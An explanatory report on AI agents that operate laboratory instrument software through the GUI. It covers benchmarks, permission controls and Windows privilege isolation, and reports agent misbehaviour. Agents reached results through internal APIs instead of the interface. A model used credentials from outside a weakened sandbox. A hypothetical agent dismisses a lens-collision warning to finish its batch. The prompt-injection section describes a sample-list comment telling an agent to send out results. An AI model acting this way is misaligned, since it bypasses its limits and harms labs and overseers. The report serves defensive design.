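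Bradbury and colleagues tested MUSCLE on a mixture of six steroids. On a Thermo Scientific instrument, it varied 10 settings over 200 analyses in about 48 hours. The first 20 analyses used random values. MUSCLE found a method that was 34.5% faster and 10% more sensitive than one an experienced chemist had optimized by hand. The team then moved the chemist's method to a Waters instrument, where MUSCLE varied nine settings and improved speed by 18.5% and sensitivity by 104%. The improvements on the Waters instrument were easier to achieve because the chemist had optimized the method for the other machine.

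MUSCLE's own code restricted it to settings and values that a person had listed. The genetic algorithm produced only one permitted value for each setting, so its output could not include an unlisted action, such as deleting a file. A computer-use agent, by contrast, can choose to click anywhere on the screen.

The analyst could edit the list, which, like Rainbow's menu of spoken commands, did not restrict other scripts on the same PC. The list also did not control which field a script entered a number in. If a visual script misidentified a field, it could enter a permitted temperature as a voltage, and only the instrument's control software or hardware could then reject the value.

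Limiting each setting to its own range can still allow bad combinations. A high flow rate and a low column temperature may each be within range, but together they can raise the pressure too far because cold liquid is more viscous. An interlock, a limit built into the instrument's hardware or firmware, can stop the pump at a maximum pressure no matter who or what chose the settings.

Ranges that are too narrow can also exclude the best setting. *OptiMS* (Williams, Chagunda and McIndoe, 2024) describes a newer program that operates a mass spectrometer's tuning window with simulated input and searches within limits set by the user. In under 25 minutes it adjusted six settings and more than tripled the signal from PFOS, an industrial chemical. The program can also test every combination on a list, and the team used it to try 275 combinations of two temperatures on three ammonium salts. All three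 salts gave their strongest signal when the ion source was at 30 °C, the lowest temperature tested. Operators typically start near the solvent's boiling point, here about 80 °C, so a list that began there would have missed the best setting.

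## AI agents that operate a desktop computer

MUSCLE chose the settings for each run, but people had written the visual scripts that entered them. A computer-use agent also chooses the clicks. The user gives it only a goal in ordinary language, such as "measure the samples on this list and export the results".

### The observe-and-act loop

These agents work in a loop, which Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) breaks into five steps:

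1. The agent's software takes a screenshot and collects a text description of what is on the screen, for example from the accessibility interface.
2. A large language model, an AI system trained on text and often on images, receives both along with the user's goal.
3. The model returns an action, such as a click on a particular button.
4. The software carries out the action.
5. The loop starts again with a new screenshot.

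Google's guide *Computer use* tells developers who build agents on its Gemini models to supply the program that receives the model's actions, such as mouse clicks, and executes them. This program is an obvious place for a permission check because every click the model outputs has to go through it.

Google's models also attach an "intent" to each action, which explains the reason for it. For the microscope software with a Save button at (412, 630), a simplified request might look like this:

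```
action: click   x: 412   y: 630
intent: "Save the current image"
```

The intent describes what the model is trying to do with a click, which a bare Windows click does not show. A check could use it to allow saving and refuse anything to do with the beam. But the model writes the intent from its own reading of the screen. If the beam panel is open and the model mistakes the beam switch for the Save button, the check receives "Save the current image" and allows a click that switches the beam.

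### How an agent differs from a script

| | Script | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the sequence? | A person, before the run | The model, step by step during the run |
| What happens when an unexpected window opens? | The script stops, waits or clicks in the wrong place, unless its author planned for the window | The model reads the window and picks a response, which may be wrong |
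| How far can someone check it beforehand? | A colleague can read every line and test every branch | Tests show how often it succeeds, but nobody can list everything it might do |
| What can change the plan midway? | Only the conditions in the script | Anything the model reads, including a dialog box, a file or an email |

Suppose an analyzer's program interrupts a batch with a dialog box that reads, "Carrier gas low. Continue?" A script written to handle only the usual warning may wait until its time limit and stop. An agent could look up the gas pressure, ask the technician or cancel the run. It could also press Continue, because its goal is to finish the batch. The technician would not know beforehand which it would do, and it might act differently the next night.

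A laboratory can regain some of a script's predictability by having the model write an AutoIt script, which a person reads and tests before the laboratory uses it, but this script will handle unexpected events no better than any other.

### From a research beta to desktop products

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released computer use as a public beta in October 2024. Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, recalls that the original demonstration ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one, with a few programs such as LibreOffice and Firefox. Anthropic's example task was filling in a form with data from a spreadsheet and the web. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with a preview called Operator, which later became ChatGPT Agent.

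By September 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI GPT-6 Astra. Furze notes that people now run such models directly on their own machines. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among its improvements. Mythos 5.2, which is for approved organizations, is the same underlying model without some of Fable's safeguards.

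GitHub, a platform for software developers, added computer use to its Copilot assistant on October 1, as a public preview for macOS and Windows. Copilot reads the screen image and the content that apps make available through accessibility features, and it can click, type, scroll and drag. GitHub (2026) says the feature can be used for "legacy and GUI-only software" with no API. The control software for many lab instruments fits that description, although GitHub's demonstration uses an expense report.

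Google's Gemini app for the Mac gained computer use on November 19, initially for paying subscribers in the United States. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents it as a way to save time on repetitive tasks. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the agent works in a background window, so the user can do other work. For now, Copilot is more relevant to laboratories than Gemini because most instrument control software runs on Windows.

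### Short tasks and long ones

The best-known test of these agents is *OSWorld*, which consists of 369 tasks in real desktop and web programs. A program checks the result of each task. When the test appeared in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports that score but argues that it overstates what agents can do. The original tasks take a person about two minutes and rarely involve more than one or two programs. XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, therefore built a harder successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, react to an email that arrives partway through,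 and ask the user about an inconsistency.

Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have an average of 27 checkpoints each. An agent completes a task only if it passes all of them, but it can earn a partial score for passing some. Opus 4.8 came first in the original tests, completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed about 13%.

Later scores look much higher. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular, and 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are probably partial scores, which give credit for checkpoints passed in unfinished tasks. Cross takes the first figure to mean that Sai could handle about three quarters of the tasks without help, but an agent that passes 73% of checkpoints may finish far fewer than 73% of tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, on which the company ranks its own agent,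 gives the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 41.5%. That is twice the best completion rate in the original tests, which makes sense only as a partial score. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, charts only completed tasks and describes those completion scores as low even for leading models.

A laboratory agent might prepare a worklist, load the method and run every sample, but then export the wrong file. It would have passed most of its checkpoints, but the technician still wouldn't have the data.

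The formula used for the cell sorter gives a rough error rate for these results. If a task takes about 300 actions and each action has the same independent chance of an uncorrected error, a completion rate of 20.6% implies about one such error in 200 actions. At that rate, a batch of 12 sorted samples, which takes 720 interactions, would finish without an uncorrected error about 3% of the time. An agent today would probably do better, because sorting is more repetitive than an expense claim and newer models make fewer errors. However, the Biohub script needed an error rate of about 7 in 100,000 for a 95% chance of completing the batch without an error.

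### Is computer use solved?

Furze, an education consultant, wrote in September 2026 that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had solved computer use "for the most part". Furze had been using Claude in a web browser to manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business administration. This is one experienced user's account of tasks whose results Furze could see and correct.

Steelman Labs had taken the opposite view in July, calling agents unreliable, slow and expensive. It cited a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam and the 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, which agents carry out in real software on Windows and Linux. Steelman Labs is developing a rival design, so it has an interest in finding the existing one inadequate. Its article also predates the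 models that impressed Furze. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, has since reported a 20% price cut from the previous version, and Anthropic says the new models generate output up to 30% faster.

Steelman Labs' main complaint is that agents often avoid the interface. In an OSWorld 2.0 hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found its internal API and sent the reservation for a suite there instead of filling in the form. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set a game's score through an API instead of playing the game. Steelman Labs attributes this to weak control of the mouse and keyboard. XLANG Lab found that the agents handled individual clicks well but failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7% of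 their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

XLANG Lab's explanation is more worrying for instruments because a missed click usually leaves something visibly undone. An agent that forgets an instruction to keep a column below 40 °C can ruin the samples even if it presses every button correctly.

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in task length and supervision. The best agents can probably handle a two-minute job, such as exporting a file, most of the time. Leaving one unsupervised for hours is harder to justify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. The tasks covered work in general, not computer use specifically.

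### What enforces the controls

The autumn 2026 products limit what an agent may do in several ways. Some controls rely on the operating system, which can block a request even if the agent's software has a fault. Others are built into the product and check only the actions that pass through them. Training can make a model less likely to attempt an unwanted action, but it cannot rule the action out.

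| Control | Example | What enforces it | Smallest thing it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate other apps and record the screen | Copilot on macOS | Operating system | All control of other apps, or all screen recording |
| Approval for each app | Copilot, Gemini | Product | One app |
| Confirmation before key actions | Gemini | Product, if something identifies the action as a key one | One action |
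| An organization's off switch | Copilot | Product | Computer use as a whole |
| Limits on files, networks and credentials | Copilot's sandbox | Operating system | A file, folder or connection |
| Separate virtual machine | OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse | Virtualization software | Access to anything outside the machine |
| Refusal by the model | Claude, Gemini and others | Training | One action, but not reliably |

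Approval for each app works as an allow list, so Gemini may use only the apps its user has chosen. Copilot asks before it controls an app, and the user can choose to always allow it. Cross (2026) points out in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* that an "Always allow" in Gemini carries over to later tasks, so the agent's access tends to grow.

Approving access to a whole program is too coarse a control for an instrument. A technician who approves the microscope program so that Copilot can save images also gives it access to the beam switch and the calibration panel. On Windows, enforcing the approval also depends on Copilot's own software, because the operating system does little to isolate ordinary programs running in the same session.

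Requiring confirmation before key actions can give finer control, but only if the product recognizes which actions are key. "Delete file" is easy to recognize, but a button labeled "Apply" may change a display color or the voltage on a detector, and a model that does not know the instrument may treat the two alike. Someone also has to be at the PC to confirm, which rules out most overnight runs. If the product asks too often, people get into the habit of pressing Yes.

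*GitHub Copilot assisted permissions generally available* (GitHub, 2026) describes a setting meant to reduce how often the user is asked for permission. A language model assesses each request to run a command, use a file path or open a web address. Requests that the model classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the user decides on the rest. However, this means that the automatic approvals depend on a model's judgment instead of a fixed rule.

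Copilot's sandbox, which restricts the commands it runs, has firmer limits. In *Local sandboxing for GitHub Copilot now generally available*, GitHub (2026) explains that the product translates a policy into the operating system's own controls on Windows, macOS and Linux. An organization can require the sandbox and prevent developers from weakening it. For example, the policy can keep Copilot's commands out of the results folder. But if Copilot clicks Delete in the instrument's control software, that software deletes the file using the technician's permissions, and a sandbox around Copilot's commands would not stop it.

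Conversely, if a laboratory checks only the clicks, an agent that can also run commands may find another way to the same result, as GPT-5.5 did with the hotel reservation. This can happen without an attacker. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

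A separate virtual machine confines both the agent's clicks and its commands. Muse and Dots can work in one on the company's servers, even when the user's computer is offline. Search Engine Journal also advises developers to use a virtual machine, a container (a lighter form of isolation) or a browser profile with few permissions. This protects the technician's email and personal files. But to run an instrument, the agent needs access to the control software, and the virtual machine does not block the dangerous buttons there while allowing the harmless ones.

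### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an outsider puts text where an AI agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The agent then follows the instruction with its user's permissions, so the operating system lets it open any folder the user can open.

A laboratory PC often displays text that its users did not write, such as collaborators' sample lists, suppliers' protocols and web pages. Suppose the comments column of a sample list contains an instruction to send the results folder to an outside address. An AI agent that reads the list may follow the instruction, whereas a script that copies the column into the control software would type it like any other comment.

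The weakness is hard to remove because the model receives the user's goal and the contents of the screen together and has to work out which words it should treat as instructions. It cannot ignore everything on the screen, since a warning about low gas should change its plan. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents notice emails that arrive during a task and adjust their work. An attacker's email would arrive in the same inbox, so the agent has to judge whether the sender is entitled to change the task.

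Requiring approval for each app only partly limits the damage an agent can do. According to Cross, Google's documentation warns that instructions in one app could trigger actions in another app that the user has approved. It also lists code editors and developer tools as riskier because they can run commands, and notes that Gemini can read login codes visible on the screen. If a technician approves both the email program and the instrument program, an email could lead the agent to change an instrument setting without leaving the approved apps. An agent with access to the instrument program alone could not read email or send data through it, but it could still encounter hostile text in an imported sample name.

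Google gives developers an optional scan that looks for hidden instructions in screenshots. Such a scan can stop some attacks before the model acts on them, but it misses any it doesn't recognize. Search Engine Journal similarly advises that cleaning up user-supplied text helps but doesn't replace a secure environment.

Training also helps, though newer models do not always resist attacks better. In its June 2026 system card, a safety report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that they resisted malicious attacks about as well as two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. On the computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between the two earlier models.

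Even a low success rate can leave a serious risk if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker who can place text in 100 sample lists then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent's account has no right to open the results folder, and no other program will open it on the agent's behalf, the attacker cannot reach that folder through the agent, however many attempts they make.

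## AI agents that operate lab instruments

In March 2026, a team of Chinese researchers presented Owl-AuraID, an AI agent that operates lab instruments using the same observe-and-act loop as a desktop agent. It controls electron microscopes, spectrometers and X-ray CT scanners through the GUI of the manufacturers' software, as a technician would.

The team found that computer-use agents were often unreliable and "far from deployment-ready" when working with unfamiliar instrument programs, though in principle they could start without preparation. People need training on these programs too, so the team first has an expert demonstrate each procedure to the system.

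### Recording an expert

During the demonstration, Owl-AuraID records the expert's mouse actions and keystrokes along with the changes on the screen. It turns the recording into a "skill", a stored procedure that the agent can use again. Replaying the recorded clicks would bring back the problems of fixed coordinates, and the next sample may need a different magnification. A skill therefore has settings that the user can change, checks on what the screen shows, and branches for different situations. A simplified skill for an electron microscope might look like this, with invented wording:

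```
Settings: voltage, working distance, magnification
1. Start the pumps. Wait until the screen shows "Vacuum ready".
2. Set the voltage and switch on the beam.
3. Adjust the focus until the edges are sharp.
   If the image is still blurred after 5 tries, stop.
4. Start the scan and export the image.
```

The agent works out the clicks for each step from the screen, so a colleague who reads the skill beforehand learns less about what the agent will click than they would from reading a script.

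A skill can also include an expert's rules of thumb. For example, an operator measuring the elements in a sample may collect data for longer if the live spectrum looks noisy, and stop early if it is already clear. The skill can store this rule as a condition.

*Owl-AuraID 1.0* calls these procedures Type-1 skills. Type-2 skills are scripts that analyze the exported data. A researcher describes the analysis in ordinary language, the agent writes the code, and the system saves the script once the researcher is satisfied. The researcher can correct a mistake in a Type-2 skill and run the analysis again, but a mistake in a Type-1 skill affects the instrument itself.

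The team decided against retraining the model for each new instrument, which would take many recorded sessions and a lot of computing time. Giving the model a manual was not enough, because a procedure can take dozens of actions and a few difficult steps cause most of the failures.

Laboratories can also import skills from public collections such as GitHub. They then don't have to demonstrate the task themselves, but they need to review an imported skill as carefully as an imported script.

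### From sample to pore sizes

In a run on a scanning electron microscope, a robot arm places the sample in the vacuum chamber. Once the chamber is closed, the agent uses a Type-1 skill to start the pumps through the control software and find the sample. It then adjusts the voltage, magnification and focus while checking the live image. When the image is good enough, the agent can use the same microscope to map the elements in a chosen region. Finally, a Type-2 skill outlines the pores in the exported images and calculates their size distribution.

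The paper describes this run but gives no success rates for any instrument. Its abstract counts ten categories of instrument, while its account of operating them mentions five. It also describes no permission controls, although the agent can run commands and edit files as well as click.

### Does an agent need the GUI?

The Owl-AuraID team considers the GUI the natural way to operate these instruments, not just a stopgap for missing APIs. The team argues that writing an interface for closed software is costly and legally uncertain, and that operating the instruments is visual work. Operators decide what to do next by looking at live images, spectra and settings panels, and text commands would lose much of that information. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that colored warnings and grayed-out buttons help an agent recover from errors. The Owl-AuraID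 team accepts that commands may be more reliable and efficient where the software is open and stable.

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents a command line for laboratory equipment, because a GUI "often hides state behind screens, widgets, and visual workflows". An engineer reviews the available commands in advance. The system checks each command's name, inputs and permitted range before the command reaches the instrument, and returns errors as text that the agent can use.

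An agent can also receive images without using the GUI. Banerjee, Wojcik and colleagues (2026) describe in *EAA* an agent at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, that focused an X-ray microscope through software tools. *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026), from MoveTheNeedle.news, reports that an agent at the same laboratory used live X-ray images to find the boundary between two regions of a chip. An agent's need to see the image therefore doesn't mean that it has to click.

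Neither GUI nor command-line control is clearly more reliable for agents. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 matched desktop tasks. The best GUI agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%, but the command-line figure rose to 69.3% after the researchers filled gaps in the available commands. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) compared the two routes on navigation and image-marking tasks, using the same model and the same underlying operations. The scores were within four points of each other, and the GUI did better in two of the four comparisons.

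Commands have a clearer advantage for permissions. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a layer that checks an agent's requests to a microscope against fixed limits. It accepts a stage tilt between −80° and +80°, so a request for 95° returns an error and never reaches the microscope. Dos Reis and Dravid deliberately call this "bounded execution" rather than safety, and they have published results only from a simulator.

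Such a check, like MUSCLE's list of ranges, still accepts a permitted number when it is entered for the wrong setting. In *TEM Agent* (2025), a language model operated a real electron microscope through predefined commands, but it interpreted words such as "tilt" and "rotation" inconsistently for different parts of the instrument.

Agents also need an interface that accepts their commands. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a shared specification for connecting agents to any device that has a programmable interface. In a trial at Carnegie Mellon University, one plate reader had only a GUI, so its driver had to work through the GUI, as AutonoMS does. The team wrote drivers for all its equipment, plus the software to coordinate them, in about eight hours, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*.

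*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a laboratory that combines the two routes needs to apply the same rules to both. Otherwise, an agent that receives an error for a 95° tilt through one route could type that value into the control software.

### Eight simulated instruments

Several of the Owl-AuraID researchers also worked on *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which does report success rates. The team built browser-based simulators of eight instruments and divided the work on them into 96 subtasks, such as closing a chamber door, setting a voltage or focusing an image. The agent sees a screenshot and acts with the mouse and keyboard, taking up to 50 steps per subtask. The team ran every subtask twice with each of 12 AI systems.

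The best of the 12 systems was GPT-5.5 with GTA1, a framework that adds planning and checking to a model. It scored 0.814 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.924 for people and 0.726 for GPT-5.5 alone. Such frameworks can also lower a model's score, as when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.620 alone and 0.456 with the VLAA-GUI framework. None of the systems used skills recorded from an expert, so these scores can't be used to estimate how much Owl-AuraID's demonstrations would help.

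The team also had GPT-5.5 attempt each instrument's full workflow ten times. It completed 21 of the 80 runs (26.3%), and none on five of the eight instruments.

| Simulated instrument | People, subtask score | GPT-5.5, subtask score | GPT-5.5, full workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element analysis (EDS) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 7 of 10 |
| Atom probe | 1.000 | 0.917 | 8 of 10 |
| X-ray diffraction | 1.000 | 0.625 | 6 of 10 |
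| Scanning electron microscope | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0 of 10 |
| Scanning probe microscope | 0.857 | 0.786 | 0 of 10 |
| Focused ion beam | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0 of 10 |
| Transmission electron microscope | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0 of 10 |
| Light microscope | 0.917 | 0.500 | 0 of 10 |

Agents had the most trouble with steps that require repeated adjustment. GTA1 passed 87% of the subtasks that involved choosing measurement settings, but only 64% of those for switching on and aligning the instrument. Aligning a laser, unlike choosing a scan rate from a menu, requires an agent to move the spot, see what changed and decide how far to move it next.

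In a closer test of this skill, the agent had to adjust the focus of the scanning electron microscope repeatedly and judge when the image was sharp. The team compared the result with a reference image. GPT-5.5 succeeded most often and produced the closest match, but in the ordinary subtask tests it failed both attempts to focus the transmission electron microscope. No system succeeded in focusing the edge of the light microscope's diaphragm, an adjustable opening that limits the light.

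### Why the subtask scores mislead

On the scanning electron microscope, GPT-5.5 passed the same ten of the 12 subtasks both times and failed the other two. Its average score of 0.833 was close to the human score of 0.917, but a full workflow requires all 12 steps, so an agent that always fails two of them never finishes. One failed subtask was choosing a specimen from a drop-down menu, which the benchmark rates as easy. The other was finding, enlarging and saving a striped region of the image, which none of the 12 systems managed.

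If each step had an independent 83.3% chance of passing, about 11% of full runs would have succeeded. The same average pass rate can therefore produce different completion rates, depending on where the failures occur.

The subtask tests also start from a correct state. Before testing whether an agent can focus the image, the software loads the sample, pumps out the air and switches on the beam. In a full run, the agent must do these steps itself, and an early mistake can ruin the later ones.

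The X-ray diffraction results are hard to reconcile with this. GPT-5.5 failed both attempts at three of the eight subtasks: choosing the specimen, setting the angles and starting the scan. Yet it completed the full workflow, which includes all three, in six of ten runs. If it had a 60% chance of passing each step, it would fail all six subtask attempts only about 0.4% of the time. The agent may do better when it has carried out the earlier steps itself, or the subtasks' prepared starting states may differ from the ones it reaches on its own. Zou and colleagues do not explain the difference.

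The samples are also small. With two runs, a subtask can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Even with ten full runs, an agent that normally completes a quarter of its workflows would fail all ten by chance about 6% of the time.

### Newer models and real instruments

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stronger models, so the LabOSBench scores probably understate what agents can do now. Recent work on real equipment suggests that repeated adjustment is less of an obstacle than it was in the simulators. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories*, Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models align three optical systems, including an interferometer. With written guidance for each task, the models could estimate how each adjustment would affect the light. When the image was ambiguous or showed no useful signal, they made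 test movements to get more information.

A Chinese company has put an agent inside an electron microscope, the AiSEM F1. *电镜也能“自己干活”？* (上海科技, 2026) reports that it took 304 usable images in 313 minutes in a demonstration, a pace the company's founder, Pan Yu, compared to that of a highly skilled operator. The microscope holds 38 samples, so a user can load it in the evening and collect the images the next morning. In *让电镜自己“上班”* (张, 2026), Pan said that the agent does not always choose the right region to photograph. It failed at first to find carbon nanotubes in a battery electrode and succeeded after the team corrected it several times. All of these claims come from the company that sells the microscope.

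The AiSEM agent uses functions built into the microscope, and the Argonne agents use software tools. Their results are therefore better evidence that agents can interpret images than that agents can reliably operate an ordinary control program by clicking.

Agents using Anthropic's hardware standard have also made mistakes on real equipment. At the drug company Genentech, Claude coordinated a robot arm, a plate reader and a liquid dispenser. R&D World reports that bubbles in the liquid caused errors, which Claude mistook for software failures. Claude's first response produced more foam, and people had to step in.

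### When a click cannot be undone

In the laboratory, retrying a failed step may use up the rest of the sample or, as at Genentech, make the original problem worse. Retrying is often reasonable in office software, where a second attempt at a failed export usually does no harm and a user can restore a damaged spreadsheet from a backup.

Some actions destroy material even when they go as planned. A focused ion beam, for example, cuts into a sample to expose what is underneath. One LabOSBench subtask requires the agent to choose the cutting pattern and click in the correct region. Resetting the page undoes a bad cut in the simulator, but a real beam would have permanently removed material, possibly from the only specimen.

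Other mistakes can damage the instrument. A scanning probe microscope uses a motor to lower a fine tip toward the sample, and GPT-5.5 failed this subtask in both runs. On a real microscope, driving the motor too far can break the tip. Instruments that use X-rays, high voltages, strong lasers or toxic gases can also injure people, especially if someone is working on the equipment when an agent starts it remotely.

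LabOSBench does not measure these risks. Its subtask score records whether the agent reaches the goal within 50 steps, so an agent can click the wrong controls several times and still pass. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that simulators cannot fully reproduce calibration errors, safety limits or the ways real equipment fails. They ask for human supervision, permission control, a log of operations and safety interlocks before anyone connects such an agent to a real instrument.

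### A warning pop-up at night

Suppose an agent is photographing 20 samples overnight on an electron microscope, and one is taller than the rest. As the agent tilts the tall one, the control software opens a pop-up: "Sample may touch the lens. Continue?" The agent's goal is to photograph all 20 samples, so it presses OK.

A supervisor at the microscope would probably cancel the movement, but nobody is there overnight. The agent's software could pause at every pop-up and send the technician a screenshot, as the Biohub team's program does for its cell sorter, but if the technician is asleep, the laboratory loses the rest of the night's work. An emergency stop, like the one in the chromatography system described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), helps only if someone is watching.

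Ren and colleagues suggest asking for human approval before an agent moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up a sample. On an electron microscope, many steps in a run would need approval. The technician could approve the whole plan in the evening, but would do so without knowing about any warning that appeared later.

A permission rule has to distinguish this pop-up from harmless ones. LabOSBench's atom probe workflow ends with clicking Finish and closing a pop-up, so a ban on closing pop-ups would stop the agent from finishing legitimate work. A check that can read the window's text as well as the "OK" label could let the agent close listed pop-ups and stop the run at any other. Someone has to write that list and update it when the maker changes the wording, but an outdated list would usually stop a run unnecessarily rather than let a dangerous one continue.

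If the agent had only a command interface, the laboratory could withhold the command that confirms a warning. A limit on the tilt angle might not help, because a tilt of 40° is well within dos Reis and Dravid's range but is safe only at some sample heights.

In the morning, the technician could see in a log that the agent pressed OK at 3:12, and could read the warning in a saved screenshot. The laboratory could then change the skill so the agent stops at this warning next time, though the lens might already be damaged.

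If the maker has fitted an interlock that stops the stage on contact, it could limit the damage even after the agent has pressed OK. It would not help with a warning that the beam is burning a delicate sample, because the microscope itself is working normally.

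## Windows: blocking input between privilege levels and separating the agent's account

The agent that pressed OK overnight ran in the technician's session, so it had all the technician's rights. Most instrument PCs run Windows, which since 2007 has prevented programs with ordinary rights from sending simulated clicks to programs running with administrator rights. Since 2025, Microsoft has also been building separate accounts and desktops for AI agents.

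### Why any program could press any button

Early versions of Windows let any program send messages to any window on the same desktop. A PC usually had one user, who had chosen all the programs on it. Those programs used messages to work together, and screen readers and scripting tools depended on them too. A message does not identify its sender, so the receiving program could not reject messages from unknown programs.

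This became dangerous when programs with different rights shared a screen. An antivirus program, for example, might have full control of the computer but show its window on an ordinary user's desktop. A hostile program running as that user could send messages to the window and sometimes gain the antivirus program's rights. Security researchers in the early 2000s called this a shatter attack.

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007, introduced integrity levels, which rank running programs by how far Windows trusts them. Ordinary programs run at the medium level, programs that someone starts "as administrator" run at the high level, and a program cannot raise its own level. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* explains that Vista records each program's level in its access token, the record of identity and rights that Windows attaches to a running program.

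User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) applies these levels to windows. It stops a program from sending most kinds of message to a program at a higher level, and from using SendInput or keyboard hooks on it. A script therefore can't get round UIPI by posting a message instead of inserting an input event, though that would get it past a filter on the input queue. UI Automation has a similar restriction.

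Screen readers have to work with every program on the PC, so Windows makes an exception for accessibility tools that declare an attribute called uiAccess. Microsoft requires these tools to be digitally signed and to run from the Program Files or system32 folder, where an ordinary user cannot replace them. An administrator must change a separate policy before any software can simulate Ctrl+Alt+Del.

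Windows also protects the prompt for permission to run a program as administrator by showing it, by default, on a separate screen that ordinary programs can't send input to. Otherwise, a script could request administrator rights and click Yes itself.

### Two programs and one technician

Suppose a technician opens an analyzer's control program and an autosampler's control program, then starts a script that operates both. All three run at the medium level under the same account, so UIPI lets the script press every button in either program. The outcome changes only if one of them runs as administrator:

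| Control program runs as | Script runs as | Buttons the script can press | What else the script can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Ordinary user | All | Anything the technician can change |
| Administrator | Ordinary user | None | Anything the technician can change |
| Administrator | Administrator | All | Almost anything on the PC |

None of these arrangements can allow a script to start a measurement while preventing it from changing the calibration. UIPI compares the privilege levels of two programs, so it can only block all input from one to the other or none of it.

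Microsoft warns that when UIPI blocks input that a script sends with SendInput, neither the function's return value nor its error code identifies UIPI as the cause. AutoIt's *Function Reference* lists an error for when Windows accepts no events, and it attributes this to another thread blocking the input. A technician who sees that error could waste time looking for the wrong fault.

A script that doesn't check the screen could do more harm. If only the analyzer's program runs as administrator, the script can still operate the autosampler. The autosampler would push its needle into one vial after another, but the analyzer would measure nothing because Windows would block the script's clicks in the analyzer's program.

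UIPI does not hide the screen, however, so an ordinary script can still take a screenshot that includes a program running as administrator. This would be enough for some setups. For example, if Isodat ran as administrator, the script for Carvalho's solids autosampler could probably still read the status line it needs from the screen, without being able to press anything in Isodat.

### When the instrument program needs an administrator

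Some old instrument programs run only as administrator. They may date from when most people used Windows with full rights, and they may save settings in a folder that newer versions of Windows protect. A script that operates such a program normally has to run as administrator too.

The rule thus gives the laboratory a reason to grant the script more rights than it needs, contrary to the principle of least privilege. A script that only needs to press Start and Export can then also install software, change the PC's clock and delete other users' files. A wrong click could do much more damage, and so could anyone who manages to edit the script.

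Some scripting functions had this problem even with ordinary target programs. Microsoft's developer post *USER & GDI Compat, part 4* says that SendKeys, which simulates keystrokes in Visual Basic and Windows Forms, did not work at the time unless the program using it ran at the highest privilege level. Microsoft was looking into alternatives.

A laboratory can often avoid the problem by finding out why the control program needs administrator rights. If it needs them only to write to one protected folder, an administrator can give the technicians' accounts permission to write there. The program and the script can then both run at the medium level. Finding the cause takes some investigation, and the instrument's maker may decline to support a PC with altered permissions.

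The laboratory could also turn the script into a signed program with uiAccess. The program could then operate the control program without having administrator rights itself, so a faulty file command in the script would do less damage. But uiAccess would let it send input to every program on the desktop, and the laboratory would have to sign and reinstall it after each change.

A laboratory that wants no scripts could do the reverse and run the control program as administrator. Technicians without the administrator password could then operate it by hand but not by script. However, the program's Open and Save windows would also have administrator rights, so a technician could use them to overwrite or delete files that Windows normally protects. Someone with the password would have to start the program or set up Windows to start it automatically.

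### A separate account for the agent

UIPI cannot separate an agent from its user if both run ordinary programs in one session. The agent and user also share a cursor and a keyboard. SendInput does not reset keys that are already down, so a technician who is holding Shift can change what a script types. In 2010, Microsoft described a customer who wanted several people to use different programs on one desktop at the same time. The customer had tried posting messages to each program, which did not work, and SendInput could not help because it cannot control which program receives the input.

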